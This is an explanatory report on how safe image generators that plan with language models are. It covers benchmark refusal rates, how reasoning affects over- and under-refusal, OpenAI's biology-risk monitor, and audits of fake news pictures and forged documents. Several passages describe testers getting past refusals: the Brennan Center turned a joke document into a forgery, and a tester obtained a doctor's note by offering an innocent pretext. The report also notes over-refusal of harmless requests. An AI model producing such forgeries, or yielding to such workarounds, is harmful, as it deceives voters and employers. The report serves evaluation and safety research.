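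When Zhang and colleagues rewrote their risky prompts to make the meaning clear, diffusion models lost their safety advantage. Janus Pro produced a risky picture for 88.8 percent of the rewritten prompts, close to the 90.3 percent for HiDream, a diffusion model. Diffusion models seem safer only when the request is hard to understand.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) included commercial systems. It requested each of a set of harmful target pictures in several ways, for example with text alone or by combining existing pictures. From text alone, GPT-5 produced a harmful picture in 26.4 percent of cases, Google's Gemini 2.5 in 44.0 percent, and BAGEL in 66.8 percent. The commercial products presumably interpret requests better than BAGEL, so their lower rates must come from a higher $r$. Whenever the two commercial systems refused to produce a picture, it was because the surrounding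 product blocked the request, never because the model declined in words.

When the task was to combine pictures, GPT-5's rate rose to 34.8 percent, while the rate for OmniGen2, an open model, fell from 55.8 to 26.1 percent. Open models in this test drew something whether or not the request was safe, so OmniGen2's lower rate can't be due to refusals. It is most likely due to trouble with the harder task. Without this explanation, the rates on this task would make OmniGen2 look safer than GPT-5.

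A model that can draw a harmful scene may also be unable to recognise it as harmful. Lee and colleagues asked the models to judge their own output, and most agreed with outside judges only about 60 percent of the time.

Engineers can even lose a language model's existing refusals when they build an image generator from it. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared BAGEL with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the language model it was built from. On malicious requests for text, the language model gave an unsafe answer 1.9 percent of the time, and BAGEL did so 46.3 percent of the time. The combined probability of starting an answer with a token typical of a refusal was 0.942 for the language model and about 0.00002 for BAGEL.

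None of the open unified models that Peng and colleagues tested refused any of the picture requests. BAGEL's output was still safe for 63.6 percent of these requests, ranging from 82.2 percent for privacy to 30.0 percent for physical and mental harm. Peng and colleagues suggest that the privacy score may only mean that BAGEL can't draw recognisable people. If so, a planner that attaches a photograph from the web would remove that protection.

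### Does a better generator do more harm?

Several studies report that more capable generators are riskier, but the evidence is uneven. Lee and colleagues call the link between drawing skill and harmful pictures strong because they found a correlation of 0.53 across four models. With so few models, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero nearly half the time.

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent commercial image generators on 669 prompts for pictures that would help someone do harm, such as forged records. The generators refused 2.45 percent of the prompts on average, and GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38 percent. Three language models graded each picture from 1 to 5 for how closely it followed the prompt and, separately, for how fully it achieved the harmful aim. Ranking the generators by their average on each grade gave nearly the same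 order (rank correlation 0.96).

Much of that correlation is built into the test, because when a prompt asks for something harmful, a picture that follows it closely will usually achieve the harmful aim. The refusal rates are more informative, because the better models didn't offset their skill by refusing more often. Google's original Nano Banana refused 2.69 percent of the prompts, and Nano Banana Pro, which reasons before it draws, refused 2.54 percent. The share of pictures graded above 4 for achieving the harmful aim was 24.8 percent for the original and 85.6 percent for Pro. In the terms used above, $u$ rose and $r$ hardly changed. Pro also renders lettering better, so its reasoning may not be the main cause of the increase.

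*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports human ratings of 1,500 pictures that five open models made from harmful prompts. FLUX.1-dev, one of the more capable models, produced clearly realistic harmful pictures in 30.9 percent of cases. Harmful wording didn't make the pictures much less plausible, so for prompts of this kind, these models had no accidental protection that better understanding could remove.

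### Understanding without a written plan

The unified models in the CISPA-led study generated images directly from the prompt. Two of them, TokenFlow and VILA-U, can't write text while generating images. The study therefore measures the effect of better understanding without the written step that a planner adds.

Leng and colleagues suspected that a model might make a harmful prompt worse by elaborating on it. To test this, they asked BAGEL, Janus and Janus Pro to rephrase the long prompts, then measured the toxicity of the wording with Google's Perspective API on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.368 to 0.247 for BAGEL, 0.210 for Janus and 0.117 for Janus Pro, so their suspicion was wrong as far as wording goes.

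A calmer description can still lead to the same picture, because "blood covers the floor" is less toxic as language than a line of insults but easier to draw. The team didn't generate pictures from the rephrased prompts, but the result fits the concern that a planner's neutral wording gives a prompt check less to detect.

Written planning raises $u$, at least on harmless tasks. In *Thinking in Pictures* (2026), written reasoning before drawing raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Image's score from 59.1 to 66.5 out of 100. The effect was larger in *GenOlympiad* (2026), a set of tasks chosen to be at the limit of what image models can do. GPT-Image-2.5's score under strict grading rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts. A weaker rewriting model made almost no difference, so the gain depends on how good the planner is.

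If $u$ for harmful requests rose by the same factor of 2.2, a system that had refused nothing before could keep $h$ unchanged only by stopping about 55 percent of the harmful requests it understood. This is only an illustration, since most harmful requests are much easier to draw than these tasks.

The effect of reasoning on $r$ is less predictable. OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0, in which thinking mode produced violating pictures less than a third as often as instant mode, points to a large increase. Experiments on language models are less encouraging. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports results for Qwen3, a family of models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights. With reasoning on, the share of unsafe answers rose at all four sizes tested:

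| Size (weights) | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increase was statistically significant for the three smaller models. The figures don't apply directly to a commercial image planner, because these models are small by current standards and a written answer can become unsafe just by being more complete.

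*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) also examines harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply too readily with harmful requests, while GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, shifted towards refusing too much. Reasoning didn't consistently reduce both errors in any of the models, and there was a trade-off between the two. OpenAI's April test gives no figure for blocked harmless requests, so it can't show whether thinking mode avoided this trade-off.

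## Dangerous instructions and convincing fakes

Most of the harmful pictures discussed so far do harm through the scene they show, but a poster of numbered laboratory steps or a forged doctor's note does harm mostly through its text. Older generators could hardly make either, because they drew shapes that only resembled letters. A generator that produces legible text can draw a page of instructions, a bank statement or a screenshot of a news broadcast. A planner that has learned the facts, or can look them up, can supply the right quantities, names and dates.

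A classifier trained on nudity and gore learns to recognise skin and wounds. That training doesn't help it recognise a diagram of a chemical process as dangerous, or distinguish a correct diagram from one with a wrong temperature, which may differ by a few pixels. A check for dangerous instructions has to read the text in the image, identify the procedure and judge whether the image would help someone carry it out, which takes expert knowledge. A developer can avoid that judgement by blocking the whole subject, whether or not the instructions are correct, but the check then also blocks some ordinary textbook pages.

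### An expert's review of infographics

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 for this risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for tracking abilities that could lead to severe harm. The framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI set the last two aside because an image model can't create and run code. For biology and chemistry, it wrote prompts meant to produce images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make a dangerous substance. A bioweapons expert examined the results.

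In "limited cases", the expert found the pictures accurate enough that they could help a novice with a harmful task. OpenAI doesn't report how many pictures the expert saw, how many were accurate, or whether they came from thinking mode or instant mode. The expert also judged the pictures rather than people's success in using them. To measure how much the pictures help, researchers would have to compare novices who had them with novices who had only a search engine.

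OpenAI responded by setting its safeguards as if the model had high capability in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the safety document for an earlier product, defines high capability as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent had this capability either, and applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

Images also call for caution because filtering dangerous biology out of a company's written answers does little good if a user can ask for the same answer as a poster.

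### The monitor and its 772 test images

The main safeguard is a version of OpenAI's biological safety policy written for images. The safety reasoning model applies it to both inputs and finished pictures. The input check matters because a user could upload an incomplete diagram and ask for the missing part.

OpenAI tested this monitor on 772 images "that fell into this risk category". It reported that recall and precision were comparable to those of its similar monitors for text, but published no figures for Images 2.0. Precision is the share of flagged images that violate the policy. If all 772 images were violations, any monitor's precision would be 100 percent, because every flag would be correct. So either the set included harmless images, or OpenAI measured precision on something else.

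Good precision on a test set can also turn into poor precision in daily use, where violations are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of images that violate the policy, $R$ the monitor's recall, and $F$ the share of harmless images it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose $R$ is 0.9 and $F$ is 0.001. On a test set where half the images are violations, precision is 99.9 percent. If only one image in a million is a violation, precision falls to about 0.09 percent, and the monitor blocks roughly 1,100 harmless images for each harmful one it catches. These values are invented, and readers need the real monitor's $R$ and $F$ to know how it behaves.

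### Drawing the answer to a test question

OpenAI evaluated Images 2.5 with the scratchpad test mentioned earlier, in which the image model draws its working and its final answer in one picture and only the answer is graded. Drawing the working gives the model room to reason. The questions came from existing tests of language models' biological and cyber abilities.

Neither Images 2.5 model crossed the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, though OpenAI gave no scores. It kept the stricter biological safeguards anyway. The cyber test is new. In September, OpenAI used the argument about running code to rule out only self-improvement.

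The April and September findings are compatible because they concern different things. A few accurate infographics show that a model can sometimes draw useful instructions. The High threshold concerns meaningful help towards severe harm, and the test questions are a proxy for that help. A model could reproduce a well-known procedure correctly and still fail questions about what to do when the procedure goes wrong.

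The September method could also underestimate the risk. If the model knows the answer but garbles the lettering, the answer counts as wrong. OpenAI doesn't mention web search or a separate planner in this test. In ordinary use, a stronger language model may work out the content and give the image model a finished text to draw. The danger would then depend on the language model's knowledge and refusals, whatever the image model scored by itself. The results also don't show that Images 2.5 is less capable than 2.0, because OpenAI hasn't published results from the same method for both. Keeping the safeguards was therefore reasonable even after a result below the threshold.

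### False news pictures from Nano Banana Pro

Unlike instructions, which have to work, a fake only has to be believable. *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) describes how NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested Google's Nano Banana Pro within two weeks of its release. NewsGuard chose 30 false claims that had spread in October and November 2025, five each on health, US politics, European politics, the Middle East, Russian influence operations and well-known brands. Its analysts turned each claim into a short prompt.

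The model drew all 30 claims on the first attempt, including all nine that involved public figures. The pictures included a Russian passport for Ukraine's president, a graph supposedly showing that measles protects against cancer, and a news broadcast of a tariff announcement that Donald Trump never made. The true success rate for prompts of this kind is therefore probably at least 88 percent, although NewsGuard had kept only claims that a picture could plausibly support.

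For three of the claims, the model added a persuasive detail that the prompt didn't contain. When asked for an MSNBC news broadcast, it showed one of the channel's real presenters. Another prompt mentioned the chief executive of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel without naming her, and the model put her real name in an invented account handle on the fake post. A forger would otherwise have had to look up these details.

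Chomnalez and Rubinson suspect that the model found the name by searching the web. The name may also have come from its training data, since Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* says the model draws on world knowledge as well as real-time information. The handle was invented, so the model made up at least some of the detail. With only three cases out of 30, the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 27 percent.

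Google asked to see the pictures but did not comment after NewsGuard sent them. Its general policy forbids using its AI to mislead people, including about elections and health. The pictures had a visible watermark, which NewsGuard could crop out, and an invisible one called SynthID.

### Sixteen of twenty candidates

In the weeks before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, NewsGuard tested Images 2.5 by asking it for compromising pictures of ten Democratic and ten Republican candidates. The generator produced 16 of the 20, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT fabricó imágenes falsas de candidatos al Congreso de Estados Unidos* (2026). One showed a Senate candidate at a party with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, although there is no evidence that the two ever met. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company bans using its tools to interfere in elections and acts against users who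 try, which doesn't explain why the checks let the pictures through.

NewsGuard's result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own September test, in which the larger Images 2.5 model showed a violating picture for only 0.35 percent of political prompts. The rate was 1.64 percent for a category called "other", which includes compromising depictions of real people. NewsGuard made only 20 requests, but with a result of 80 percent, a true rate below about 56 percent is implausible.

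The two tests probably count different things. OpenAI's grader records a failure only if it judges that a picture breaks the rules, so a picture of a candidate at a party may count as safe. The "other" category also mixes real people with religious satire and attempts to get past the safeguards, so a high failure rate for candidates might not show up in the category's average. OpenAI could settle this by running its grader on NewsGuard's 16 pictures.

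Image generators were producing election fakes before they began planning with a language model. In March 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tried 40 prompts about that year's presidential election on four generators and got disinformation in 41 percent of the 160 runs. But ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every request for a picture of a candidate, according to Reuters' *Watchdog Group Says OpenAI and Microsoft AI Tools Can Create Election Misinformation*. The generators were more likely to depict election fraud, such as ballots in the trash, than candidates.

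OpenAI then changed its rules in March 2025 to let its new GPT-4o image generator depict public figures. The company told reporters that it wanted to allow satire and political commentary and that public figures could opt out, according to CBC News' *ChatGPT now lets users create fake images of politicians*. Geo News' *AI tools fabricate Epstein images 'in seconds', says study* reports that in a NewsGuard test in February 2026, ChatGPT still declined to show Epstein with any of the politicians requested, while Google's Gemini refused to show Epstein with Trump but showed him with four other leaders.

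These tests used different people and different wording, so they don't form a trend. But they do show that a company's rules can matter more than its technology. ChatGPT was able to draw candidates in 2024, but OpenAI didn't allow it. That policy decision may explain much of the difference between no candidates then and 16 of 20 in 2026.

### Forged papers

A forged document benefits more from planning than a party scene does, because it needs the right seal, the right office and a plausible signatory. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tried to create such documents in 2026. Lawrence Norden, one of its researchers, said in an interview that every tool his team used produced a fair number of deceptive pictures or other media (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*). He said the tools often added government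 seals and real officials that nobody had requested. This supports NewsGuard's observation about Nano Banana Pro, but Norden gave no rates.

In one case, the team asked ChatGPT for a federal document about a cover-up of election fraud. The model, which Norden believed was running in thinking mode, refused and offered a joke version from a "Department of Hypothetical Security", marked as fake. The team accepted, then had the instant model remove the marking and insert the real department's name. The first answer was a good safe completion because the document was obviously a joke, but it also gave the team a finished layout that needed only two small edits.

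The following month, with Images 2.5, OpenAI described a combined analysis of pictures and prompts that is meant to catch malicious edits of this kind. Nobody has published a test of whether it would have stopped this one.

Other forgeries need no research. AppleInsider.ru, a Russian technology site, had Images 2.0 draw a chat message supposedly from Apple's chief executive and a handwritten doctor's note with stamps, and called the note almost flawless. The tester supplied the wording of both. The model at first refused to draw the note as a suspected forgery, but drew it after the tester gave an innocent explanation. A stated purpose is poor evidence here, because the note can deceive an employer whatever the user said about it.

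Fake documents of this type already circulate, though the tools used to make them are usually unknown. Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* reports that after immigration agents killed two people in Minneapolis in early 2026, social media users shared fake scenes of the killings and fake screenshots of arrest records.

### Cartoons instead of photographs

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI began using cartoons to answer requests for scenes of election interference or scenes that might discourage voting. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that this leaves room for illustration and commentary but makes people less likely to mistake an imagined scene for evidence. Users can see this safe completion at once, whereas they might not notice if the model left a wound out of a poster without saying so.

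Journalists soon tried to get around the measure. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes* (2026) reports that a request for a photorealistic picture of someone stuffing mail ballots into a drop box produced a cartoon, even on a second attempt. Clubic's *Face aux deepfakes électoraux, OpenAI mise sur une parade inattendue* reports mixed results in France. A request for riot police blocking a polling station produced only drawings, however much the testers insisted. A request for an official stuffing a ballot box in a town hall produced a drawing at first, then a photorealistic image when they asked for one. The measure sometimes fails, but these attempts are too few to establish how often.

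In a Brennan Center study from 22 October, the standard version of ChatGPT also produced cartoons when asked for photographs of election fraud. Infobae contrasts this with NewsGuard's 16 pictures and suggests that the newer generator and the focus on real people might explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's new rule covers interference and discouraging scenes, but not a candidate at a party with a criminal. When asked about its own approach, Google referred to an election policy that mentions extra protection against misleading pictures but doesn't explain how that protection works.

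People who want to check a suspicious picture can't rely on a chatbot. Norden's team found that the chatbots were all bad at recognising AI pictures, including ones they had made themselves, and sometimes credited these pictures to real photographers. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that most of the models it tested mistook an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window for a real photograph. OpenAI is previewing a public tool that can confirm a picture came from OpenAI by looking for a SynthID watermark and C2PA metadata.

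### What planning and search add to a fake

OpenAI warns in the cards for both Images 2.0 and 2.5 that the model could make more convincing deepfakes without safeguards, including political and sexual pictures of real people. It attributes this to "heightened realism" and doesn't mention reasoning or search. That explanation seems right for many fakes, as the table shows.

| Fake | What it mainly depends on | Evidence that planning or search helped |
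|---|---|---|
| A doctor's note in the user's own words | Legible handwriting and stamps | None |
| A candidate at a party with a criminal | A recognisable face and rules that permit it | None published |
| A private person in an invented scene | An uploaded photograph | None |
| A news broadcast with the channel's real presenter | A recognisable face and knowledge of the channel | Unrequested details in 3 of 30 pictures, including this one |
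| A government document with a seal and a real official | Legible text and knowledge of the department | Norden's account, without a rate |

Pictures of private people show most clearly that a generator can make a realistic image without doing research, because the user supplies the face. Growcoot (2026), in *I Turned Jordan Drake Into a Knight Using ChatGPT's New Image Model*, tried this with photographs of a colleague. The first picture from Images 2.5 looked little like him. The second resembled him "unnervingly", although the lettering on his camera was mangled and his fingers seemed to be inside it. A stranger who saw only the face might well believe the picture. Two attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, but someone who wants to deceive can keep trying and use only the best result.

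Even the last two rows of the table don't separate planning from search. A presenter's name can come from the web, the planner's memory or the renderer's training images. An honest error can also look like deliberate persuasion. When the planner copied last year's polling places onto the volunteer's leaflet, it added convincing details too.

A direct test would run the same false claims through one generator without planning, with planning but no search, and with both. People who hadn't seen the prompts could then count the unrequested details and judge whether each picture looked genuine. Comparing the first two runs would show what planning adds, and comparing the last two would show what search adds. NewsGuard tested Nano Banana Pro as Google sells it, and none of the election audits switched search off.
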